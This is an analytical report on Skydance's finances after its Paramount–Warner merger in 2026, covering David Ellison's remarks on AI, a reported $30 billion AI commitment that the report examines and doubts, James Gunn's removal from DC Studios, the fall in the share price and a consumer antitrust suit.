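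Evidence also supports Ellison's claim that the savings serve growth. Paramount nearly doubled its film releases in 2026 while cutting costs. Netflix also uses AI widely and has far less trouble with lenders, so a studio can want the technology without having a debt problem. Ellison was already calling AI "a creative unlock" and citing *The Terminator* in August, before the merger but after the decision to borrow for it, so those remarks are weak evidence of his motives.

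Both accounts probably overstate AI's current role in the plan. Most of the measures are standard after a merger, and Skydance would need them even if its programmers didn't use AI.

What happens to those programmers may be the best early test of Ellison's account. Once Paramount+ and HBO Max share a platform, Skydance will need fewer programmers to maintain it. It could have the rest build better recommendations, or a *PAW Patrol* dog that talks to children. But merging the technical teams is part of its plan to save $1.4 billion on technology, so many of them will probably lose their jobs instead.

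## The reported $30 billion AI commitment

The Russian film trade press supposedly linked a $30 billion AI commitment to Ellison's November remarks, but the original article has not been found. No known filing, company statement or supplier's announcement supports the figure. At its full rate of $6 billion a year, Skydance's savings plan would take five years to pay for a programme of that size.

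Without the article, we can't tell who was supposed to pay, what the money was for or how many years it covered. Neither Фильм Про's October article on Skydance's finances nor its later one on Ellison and Musk mentions an AI commitment. Another trade publication, such as ProfiCinema or the Bulletin of the Film Distributor, may have published the article.

Other accounts of the earnings call don't support the reported $30 billion commitment either. InternetUA covers Ellison's hopes for cheaper production and the AI tools his company is developing, but the only dollar amounts in its summary are his figures for *The Terminator*. Managers also indicated on the call that they would decide case by case whether to build AI tools or bring in partners. If the company had already committed $30 billion, it would probably have made more of those decisions.

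### What counts as a commitment

Strictly speaking, a commitment is a signed obligation, and a company that backs out of one usually owes money. Paramount's contract with the UFC is a good example. BusinessWorld's *David Ellison races to rebuild Paramount’s mountain of content* gives the partner, the price ($7.7 billion), the length (seven years) and what Paramount gets (exclusive American streaming and broadcast rights). The untraced AI report gives a price but no partner, length or description of what the company would get.

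Journalists also use the word for much looser things.

| Type of figure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commitment | The company must pay | $7.7 billion for UFC rights |
| Guarantee | Someone must pay if others don't | Larry Ellison's backing for the Warner bid |
| Budget | Managers plan to spend the money but can change their minds | Skydance's yearly spending on films and programmes |
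| Forecast | Managers expect something to happen | More than $10 billion of free cash flow by 2030 |
| Journalist's sum | A writer adds up or multiplies other figures | An invented $3 billion a year, reported as "$30 billion" over ten years |

The reported AI "commitment" could have begun as a budget or forecast that mentioned AI and come to sound firmer as people repeated it, as happened with Larry Ellison's backing for his son's bid. *Billionaire Larry Ellison comes to his son's rescue* (Smith, 2025) reports that he agreed in December 2025 to guarantee more than $40 billion of the financing. He would have to pay only if the other money failed to arrive, and Gulf funds later took on about half of the investors' share. Yet Фильм Про wrote in November 2026 that he had "sponsored" the deal with $40 billion.

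### Where a real one would show

American rules give a listed company four business days to report a major contract outside its ordinary business. Skydance might argue that renting computers is ordinary business. Even so, its quarterly and annual reports would have to discuss any very large sums it owed under contracts, including agreements to buy a set amount of goods or services. If the supplier were Oracle, Skydance would also have to disclose the deal because the Ellison family has an interest in both companies.

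Suppliers have their own reasons to publicise big orders. When the AI developer Anthropic committed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, the companies announced it. But a supplier's accounts alone might not reveal such a deal. Oracle had more than $500 billion of contracted future revenue in late 2025, so another $30 billion would be hard to spot unless Oracle named the customer.

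Skydance has had little time to publish accounts for the merged company. The annual report for 2026, due early next year, will be the first to set out its obligations in full. Management plans to publish combined accounts for the two companies before its next earnings call and will give a full forecast for 2027 on the call, 中金在线 reports. It also plans an investor day in the first half of 2027. If no large AI contract appears in any of these, that will be stronger evidence against the reported commitment than the company's silence so far.

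The stock market's reaction provides some evidence about the reported commitment. Skydance shares fell 8.7% to $7.94 on the day after the call. EconoTimes links the fall to a warning that Warner's films could reduce fourth-quarter profit by up to $200 million, while Manfredi points to lower-than-expected earnings and the company's forecasts. A $30 billion commitment would be 150 times that possible reduction, so investors and analysts would hardly have overlooked it.

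Reporters would also have noticed a $30 billion commitment. *Elon Musk makes $1 billion investment in Ellison's Skydance* (Goswami, 2026) first reported Musk's investment, and the Russian trade press picked it up within a day. Ellison has since confirmed that Musk is a shareholder, but not how much he invested, Фильм Про reports. It would be strange for a sum 30 times the reported $1 billion to appear in only one trade publication.

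### What Skydance spends and what it is worth

Skydance puts its yearly revenue at nearly $70 billion. Veiga cites a slightly lower calculation by the data company FactSet, which put the combined revenue of Paramount and Warner at $65.3 billion in the year to June.

Most of that money goes on films and programmes. Cheng and colleagues put the company's content spending at $40 billion in their October headline, while Manfredi has reported a plan for more than $30 billion a year. The figures are compatible, since Manfredi's is a minimum, but they may differ in what they include, such as sports rights. Earnings of about $10 billion on revenue of $70 billion imply running costs of about $60 billion, of which content would make up between half and two thirds.

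The stock market valued the merged company at less than $40 billion in October, according to Фильм Про, which cites *Variety*. Paramount Skydance and Warner had together been worth about $88 billion the day before the merger, and the article presents the drop as investors' judgment of the price Ellison paid. But most of the drop occurred because Warner's shares, which made up almost $78 billion of that total, ceased to exist when the buyer paid their owners in cash.

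A fairer comparison adds Paramount Skydance's value of about $11 billion to the $47 billion that investors had agreed to put in. If the market had thought Warner was worth what the buyer paid, the merged company would have been worth about $58 billion. By that measure, investors took at least $18 billion off its value.

Part of the fall had a technical cause. Skydance had issued 471 million warrants, each letting its holder buy a share for $12 at any time in the next ten years. The stock exchange adjusted the share price to account for them, and index funds sold their warrants. The funds' selling triggered further selling by automated trading systems, and the shares fell 22% in a day, Фильм Про reports. Some of the company's value had also moved from the shares to the warrants, so the market value of the shares alone slightly understates what investors own.

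A $30 billion commitment would equal at least three quarters of that market value. Skydance could not easily borrow the money, given its debts. If an outside investor paid $30 billion for new shares at October's valuation, that investor would own at least 43% of the enlarged company (30/70). John Malone has suggested that Musk's SpaceX might invest in Skydance and distribute its programmes worldwide, according to Фильм Про, but this is an outsider's prediction, and he did not say the investment would be $30 billion.

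### Three, five or ten years

The length of a commitment matters as much as the total. The table assumes equal annual payments, starting in January 2027, on top of everything Skydance already plans to spend.

| | Over three years | Over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $10 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Share of $70 billion revenue | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| Compared with $40 billion of content spending | 25% | 15% | 7.5% |
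| Compared with the $10 billion cash-flow target for 2030 | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| Leverage ratio at the end of 2029, if Skydance rents computing | 9.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Leverage ratio at the end of 2029, if Skydance buys equipment | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

The last two rows start from the earlier estimate that the company needs $20 billion of yearly earnings and $60 billion of net debt by the end of 2029, a ratio of three. If spread over ten years, for example, the commitment would add $9 billion to net debt by then. Renting would also reduce yearly earnings by $3 billion, giving a ratio of 69/17, or about 4.1. Buying equipment looks better because this measure of earnings leaves out depreciation. The calculation ignores tax, extra interest and anything that AI might save or earn.

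Even spread over five years, the commitment would cause the company to miss its debt target unless AI paid for itself almost immediately. It would cost about as much each year as the interest on the company's debt, which Фильм Про puts at more than $6 billion a year. A company that expects roughly to break even on cash flow in 2027 would be reckless to take on a second bill of that size.

The figure is easier to believe if the money isn't new. Skydance might spend $400 billion on content over ten years, and 7.5% of that, or $30 billion, could go on effects, dubbing and software that use AI in some way. If the company counted the entire budget of every film and series that used any AI, it could pass $30 billion within a year without any extra spending, but such a commitment would reveal very little about its AI plans.

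### What a studio could buy with it

It is also hard to see how Skydance would spend $30 billion in new money on AI. If it gave 50,000 people AI tools at $200 a month each, it would spend $120 million a year. If it also made 20 rough versions of each of its 30 films, at the invented price of $250,000 per version used earlier, that would cost another $150 million. At $270 million a year, $30 billion would last about 111 years.

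Buying AI companies wouldn't use up the money quickly either. Netflix reportedly agreed to pay up to $600 million for InterPositive, so $30 billion would buy 50 companies at that price. Training his own large video model would cost Ellison much more than buying tools, but a studio could do it on rented computers for a small fraction of the $30 billion.

The amount makes more sense for data centres. They cost very roughly $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, including the chips, so $30 billion would pay for about 600 megawatts. Companies that develop AI or rent out computing power need sites of that size. Skydance has announced no such project, and its managers mostly describe using AI to change how existing departments work.

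### Where the number may have come from

The reported $30 billion AI commitment may be a misreading or bad translation of one of several real figures, but any such explanation is a guess.

The reported $30 billion best fits Skydance's content spending. The company, currency and amount all match Manfredi's figure of more than $30 billion a year for content, and Ellison expects AI to help make that content. A writer who mentioned the spending and AI in one sentence could easily have given the impression that the money was for AI.

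Thirty is also the number of films Skydance has promised to release each year, a commitment that a court can enforce. Фильм Про's *30 спартанцев Дэвида Эллисона* describes Ellison waving the number "like a magic wand" while he sought support for the merger. Russian trade journalists therefore knew the figure well, but for it to have become the reported AI commitment, someone would have had to add both "billion" and AI.

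The $30 billion figure could also come from confusing two earnings calls. Storyboard18 reports that in November 2025 Paramount Skydance forecast $30 billion of revenue for 2026. Someone looking for background to Ellison's remarks a year later could have found that forecast and mistaken expected revenue for planned spending.

In its Chinese text of the November 2026 call, 中金在线 gives the savings target from Ellison's first merger as more than "30亿" dollars. The character 亿 means 100 million, so 30亿 is 3 billion, but a careless translator could write $30 billion. This would explain a tenfold difference only if the Russian article drew on a Chinese source.

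The closest match involving AI is an Oracle cloud contract. In mid-2025, Oracle disclosed that the contract would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year, and news reports identified the customer as OpenAI. But OpenAI is paying Oracle, the $30 billion is an annual figure, and the Ellison who co-founded Oracle is Larry, not David.

Some coverage makes father and son easy to confuse. Diario de Cultura's *Harry Potter, Batman, CNN, TikTok y ChatGPT* (2026) describes the Ellison family as behind nearly everything its Argentine readers watch. Its introduction mentions Larry financing OpenAI's data centres in one sentence and David buying Hollywood with debt in the next, so a hurried reader could think Skydance was paying for the data centres.

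## James Gunn's departure and the reaction to Ellison's remarks

Some journalists linked Ellison's AI remarks to a change of leadership at DC Studios, Skydance's superhero division. On the morning of 9 November 2026, hours before the earnings call, Skydance announced that James Gunn and Peter Safran would stop running the division. Jeremy Latcham, a former Marvel executive, would take over on 1 December.

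Gunn had directed Marvel's *Guardians of the Galaxy* films before he and Safran, a producer, took charge of DC Studios in 2022. Gunn led the creative side and Safran the business side. Latcham replaces both of them, as president and chief creative officer. According to *James Gunn and Peter Safran Out at DC Studios* (Fuster, 2026), he was a leading executive at Marvel Studios during its first run of hits. He had also worked with Gunn before, as an executive producer of the first *Guardians* film.

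### Whether Gunn left or Ellison fired him

The official statements don't explain the change. Ellison and Kreiz thanked Gunn and Safran for "resetting the foundation" of DC Studios and said they had "complete confidence" in them to manage a smooth handover. Gunn and Safran said they were proud of their work and excited to return to telling stories. Both statements appeared in Skydance's third-quarter earnings report, according to Bam Smack Pow's *James Gunn releases a statement after stepping down from the DC Studios* (2026).

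Gunn posted a longer and franker statement on Instagram. GamesRadar+'s *James Gunn is "incredibly relieved" amid surprise DC Studios shake-up* quotes him saying he "disliked the at-times corporate nature of the job" and looked forward to "pure filmmaking". He had found it hard to divide his time between the projects he loved, the ones he didn't, and his other duties as a studio head. Popverse's *DC Studios boss James Gunn doesn’t want to be the next Kevin* reports that he turned the job down when Warner first offered it, which makes his relief believable.

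But someone can be relieved to lose a job they didn't choose to leave. *DC in Flux Again* (Fuster and Gonzalez, 2026) calls the change a firing. In The A.V. Club's *James Gunn is simply too powerful for Skydance* (2026), Sam Barsanti noted that Gunn's post named neither Ellison nor Latcham, and inferred that leaving wasn't Gunn's first choice. The omission is weak evidence, since Gunn and Safran welcomed Latcham by name in their joint statement. The events of the previous month are better evidence.

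In October, Deadline reported that both men would stay after the merger. Ellison reportedly told Gunn to keep going, according to Output Lag's *James Gunn is out at DC Studios* (2026). Barsanti, citing *The Hollywood Reporter*, writes that Ellison also visited the set of *Man of Tomorrow*, Gunn's sequel to *Superman*, and seemed confident in what he saw.

Yet Ellison was discussing Latcham for the job as early as a month before the announcement, according to a report by TheWrap cited by GamesRadar+. GamesRadar+ places those discussions before the merger, which doesn't quite fit, because the merger closed five weeks before the announcement. Either way, Ellison seems to have been considering a replacement at about the time he was reassuring Gunn.

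Smith (2026) assumed in *Superman Director James Gunn Explains Departure As DC Studios Co-Head* that something had changed Ellison's mind since the merger. But MacDonald (2026) wrote in *Gunn, Safran, Latcham* that the move "had been in the works for a bit", and TheWrap's report supports her. Ellison may still have been undecided until the last few days. 24matins' *DC Studios* (2026), a French summary of *The Hollywood Reporter*'s account, treats Friday 6 November as the turning point.

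Gunn had hinted that he might not stay. In an interview after Warner put itself up for sale, he said that DC's plans went well beyond *Man of Tomorrow*, but that whether he would carry them out himself "depends on a lot of things in life". The article *James Gunn Seemingly Addresses A Potential Exit From DC Studios* cautions that he may have meant only that the film business is unpredictable.

### The record at DC Studios

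DC Studios released three films under Gunn and Safran, including *Superman*, which grossed $618 million. If cinemas kept half of that, the studio received about $309 million, $84 million more than the film's $225 million budget. That difference probably didn't cover all the marketing, so the film would have needed income from streaming, television and toys to make a good profit.

Of the Marvel films Strange compares with *Superman*, only *The Fantastic Four: First Steps* came out the same year, and it made less, at $521 million. *Superman* was a disappointment only by the standards of Marvel's best years.

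*Supergirl* was a much clearer failure. Smith calls it a critical and commercial flop, and Bam Smack Pow reports that it did not break even. 24matins includes *Clayface* among the results that Skydance found too weak, but Barsanti thinks it made reasonable money on a much smaller budget than the other two.

The television series did better. Barsanti praises the second season of *Peacemaker* and *Lanterns*, and Cristin Milioti won an Emmy for *The Penguin*.

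Latcham inherits several unfinished projects, and Gunn will keep working on some of them.

| Project | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| *Man of Tomorrow* | Gunn is directing and Safran producing; it opens on 9 July 2027 |
| *The People V. Gorilla Grodd*, a *Superman* spin-off series | On track for HBO Max in 2027 |
| *Creature Commandos*, second season | Still to come |
| *The Batman: Part II* | In difficulty, with Steven Soderbergh helping Matt Reeves to finish it |
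| An untitled DC project | Gunn is writing it |
| *Waller*, *The Authority* and *Paradise Lost* | Cancelled before Gunn and Safran left |

Skydance therefore took away Gunn's power to choose DC's films but still wanted him to make some. This suggests that Ellison objected mainly to how Gunn ran the studio, rather than to his filmmaking.

Most of the reported reasons concern management. According to 24matins' summary, *The Hollywood Reporter* cites disappointing results and Gunn and Safran's friction with their new bosses over creative freedom. Roberts (2026), in *James Gunn And Peter Safran's DC Studios Exit Was Driven In Part*, adds cost-cutting and the poor state of Warner's film division. *The Real Reason James Gunn & Peter Safran Were Ousted* (2026) cites a report that Ellison may have cared more about the films they were planning than the ones they had released.

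In *DC Palace Coup*, Frank (2026) presents the change as part of a shift in power towards Josh Greenstein and Dana Goldberg ("Josh & Dana"), who have run Paramount's film studio since 2025.

These explanations can all be true. New owners who wanted cheaper films and more famous heroes would naturally clash with executives who were used to making their own choices. But much of this account comes from insiders, who often have a reason to favour one side after a firing.

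### Whether AI had anything to do with it

The GamesRadar+ headline begins "After ousting James Gunn, Skydance boss says AI could become …". The order of events is accurate, but a reader could easily infer that Ellison removed Gunn to make way for AI, and the article gives no evidence of that.

The two events would probably have fallen on the same day even if they were unrelated. Skydance put the DC announcement in its quarterly earnings report, as companies often do with management changes, and an earnings call follows the report. Ellison had praised AI on the previous call, in August, so he was likely to be asked about it again regardless of who was running DC.

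Stronger evidence of a connection would look like this:

| Possible evidence | What is known |
|---|---|
| A dispute between Gunn and Ellison over AI | No such dispute has come to light. The reported friction was over results, money and creative freedom |
| Opposition to AI by Gunn | He and Safran didn't mention AI in their joint statement, and it doesn't appear in the passages GamesRadar+ quotes from his post. His wider views are unclear |
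| Latcham's appointment because of an interest in AI | Ellison stressed his experience as one of Marvel Studios' founding team |
| A new AI policy at DC Studios | None has come to light |

The lack of a reported dispute over AI is some evidence that Gunn and Ellison did not have one. Several competing outlets published inside accounts within three days, and a fight over AI with the director of *Superman* would have made a bigger story than friction over budgets. Still, the two men could have disagreed in private without anyone telling a reporter.

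In October 2025, DC Comics president Jim Lee told comic-shop owners that the company would not support AI-generated stories or art, "not now, not ever", as long as he and its general manager were in charge. His promise doesn't cover DC's films. If DC Comics abandoned the promise under Skydance, that would be evidence of a wider change at DC, but not of why Gunn left a year after Lee made it.

Soderbergh's work on *The Batman: Part II* may have nothing to do with his use of generated images in his documentary about John Lennon. He has directed films for more than 35 years, nearly all without generative AI, so a studio with a troubled film has plenty of other reasons to call him.

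AI is also not needed to explain Gunn's departure, because Warner was replacing the people in charge of DC films long before AI video models existed. MacDonald lists a series of executives who tried to run the films before Gunn, including Jeff Robinov, Geoff Johns and Walter Hamada. She was more surprised that Gunn and Safran had lasted four years than that they were leaving.

Gunn's firing and Ellison's remarks about AI could be indirectly connected through money. If cost-cutting contributed to the firing, and Ellison hopes AI will make effects cheaper, both are part of the same effort to spend less on films. He also told investors that franchises matter more than ever in a world of AI, which would give him another reason to want stronger leadership at DC. However, any owner with Skydance's debts would want cheaper superhero films after *Supergirl*, with or without AI.

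### Who responded to the AI remarks

Very few people are known to have responded directly to Ellison's remarks about AI, and most of them were journalists. Strange was the most supportive. He wrote on 10 November that if Ellison meant better effects at lower cost, directed by human artists, this would do much to reassure people who fear for their jobs. Bradley Russell of GamesRadar+ was mildly sceptical the same day, calling AI a breakthrough "if you want to call it that" and suggesting that Ellison was "waxing lyrical".

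The producer Cary Woods made a similar case to Ellison's later that month. In *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, Woods (2026) describes AI as another tool, like sound, digital cameras and CGI, and hopes it will help stories reach the screen that otherwise wouldn't. He also accepts that artists have legitimate concerns about ownership, pay and consent. Woods produced *Kids* and *Gummo*, two small, strange films written by Harmony Korine, so he has more experience than most with the kind of risk Ellison says he wants to take. A conversation with a writer he works with prompted the article, and he doesn't present it as a reply to Ellison.

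On 1 October, before the call, filmmakers who use AI said at a conference run by TheWrap that people still needed to be involved in productions (Loving, 2026, *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*). One, Eliza McNitt, said the tools helped her to "communicate so much more clearly with my crew". The headline also quotes a proposal to "unplug Tilly Norwood", the synthetic performer. These directors would agree with Ellison that AI is a tool for artists, but they chose to work with it, so they can't speak for directors who refuse to.

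Barmack's sceptical column about Ellison's AI plans also came out in October, a month too early to count as a reaction.

No union or named actor, screenwriter or effects artist is known to have replied directly to Ellison, though a short post or a comment to a local reporter would be easy to miss. The British actors who signed the letter about digital doubles after the call were writing to their government, not answering Ellison.

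Their silence doesn't mean they agree with him. Ellison had made most of these remarks before, and the unions had already negotiated their AI terms for 2026. Effects artists depend on studios like Skydance for work and mostly have no union, so they have good reason not to criticise him in public. The news about Gunn also gave Hollywood reporters a more urgent story that day.

Most of the anger at Skydance that week had causes other than Ellison's AI remarks, so it would be wrong to call it a backlash against them.

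### Anger about Gunn, the merger and the cuts

Barsanti was angry that Skydance had removed someone with a distinctive point of view. He compared the firing to the work of Lex Luthor, the businessman who is Superman's enemy, and called it little more than a business decision. Roberts (2026) made a similar complaint more calmly in *James Gunn And Peter Safran's DC Exit Exposes A Bigger Hollywood Problem*, arguing that Gunn and Safran, whatever their faults, had been more daring than other studios.

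That criticism bears on Ellison's promises, even though it isn't about AI. Hours after removing two executives known for taking risks, he told investors that he wanted to take more risks on original stories. *Clayface*, a modestly budgeted film about a little-known Batman villain, looks a lot like the kind of risk he described, although it belongs to an existing franchise. If Latcham concentrates on Batman and Wonder Woman, as GamesRadar+ thinks Skydance may want, DC will probably become less adventurous.

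Other people were pleased to see Gunn go. Strange thinks Gunn spent too much time on obscure characters, gave too much work to friends and argued with fans online. Strange also writes that reactions on social media showed fans were "more than ready to move on". But people who post about a firing are not a fair sample of the audience, and Smith describes *Peacemaker*, *Creature Commandos*, *Lanterns* and *Clayface* as popular with fans. These accounts suggest that fans disagreed about Gunn, but what they thought of Ellison's views on AI is unknown.

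Opposition to the merger is older and better organised. The thousands of film workers who signed the open letter in April, seven months before Ellison's call, were worried about jobs and choice. Warner employees were gloomy in early December about layoffs. AI could make both problems worse, so some of these people may well dislike Ellison's plans for it. But they hadn't given an opinion on his "creative unlock" remark, so they shouldn't be counted as opponents of it.

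### Why the shares fell

Moadel (2026), in *Skydance Sinks 9% as Warner Bros. Film Slump Overshadows Earnings Beat*, attributes the fall of almost 9% in Skydance shares on Tuesday 10 November mainly to the weakness of Warner's films, with the debt as another likely cause. Cinelli, the chief financial officer, had warned that films already in cinemas and those still to come that year would reduce fourth-quarter earnings by $200 million. Revenue from the television networks had also fallen by 7%.

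The wider market decline explains little of the drop. When Skydance was down 9% that morning, Netflix was down 2%, Disney was down 1%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down 0.8%.

Moadel writes that Skydance's earnings beat expectations, while Manfredi writes that they fell short, possibly because they are using different measures. Analysts had expected 20 cents a share. Skydance earned 45 cents on its adjusted measure but 6 cents under standard accounting rules. Manfredi also found that many analysts were taking a "wait and see" approach because the results didn't yet include Warner.

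Debt made the fall steeper because lenders are still owed the same amount when a company loses value, so shareholders bear the loss first. If the shares were still worth just under $40 billion in total, as they were in October, a drop of 8.7% would remove about $3.4 billion. That is only 3% of the value of the whole business, which would be about $116 billion including roughly $77 billion of net debt. The $3.4 billion is about 17 times the $200 million that Cinelli warned about, which suggests that investors were worried about more than one bad quarter.

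The big fall in the share price on Tuesday was probably not a reaction to Gunn's departure. Skydance announced it at about midday in New York on Monday, so investors had nearly four hours to trade on the news before the market closed. The results came out after the close. Ellison also made his AI remarks between the two trading days, but he gave no figure for what AI would save in film production, so investors had little reason to change their estimates. The share price can't show how they would have reacted to the remarks alone.

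### The consumer lawsuit

Soon after the DC shake-up, a group of consumers who had earlier sued to block the Warner purchase refiled their antitrust lawsuit in a federal court in California, according to *Skydance Sued Again* (Manfredi, 13 November 2026). They object to the shake-up, the $6 billion of cost cuts and the plan to combine Paramount+ with HBO Max. They want the court to undo both the Warner purchase and the 2025 merger that created Paramount Skydance.

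American law allows private parties to ask a court to undo a merger, but they rarely succeed. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld an order that Steves and Sons, a Texas door maker, had won against a supplier that had bought a competitor. The order, probably the first of its kind that a private party had won at trial, required the supplier to sell one factory. Splitting up Skydance would be far harder, especially once it has merged its streaming systems and laid off staff from duplicate departments.

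The change at DC is probably the weakest of the group's three complaints. The antitrust question is whether the merger may substantially reduce competition, and one company owned DC both before and after the deal. Replacing a studio head does not reduce the number of studios audiences can choose from. The consumers could still argue that Gunn's removal shows how much one management now controls, since before October a filmmaker who fell out with Warner could take the next project to Paramount.

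The streaming plan fits an antitrust case better because Paramount+ and HBO Max used to compete for the same subscribers. If Skydance raises the price of the combined service, consumers can point to a direct cost.
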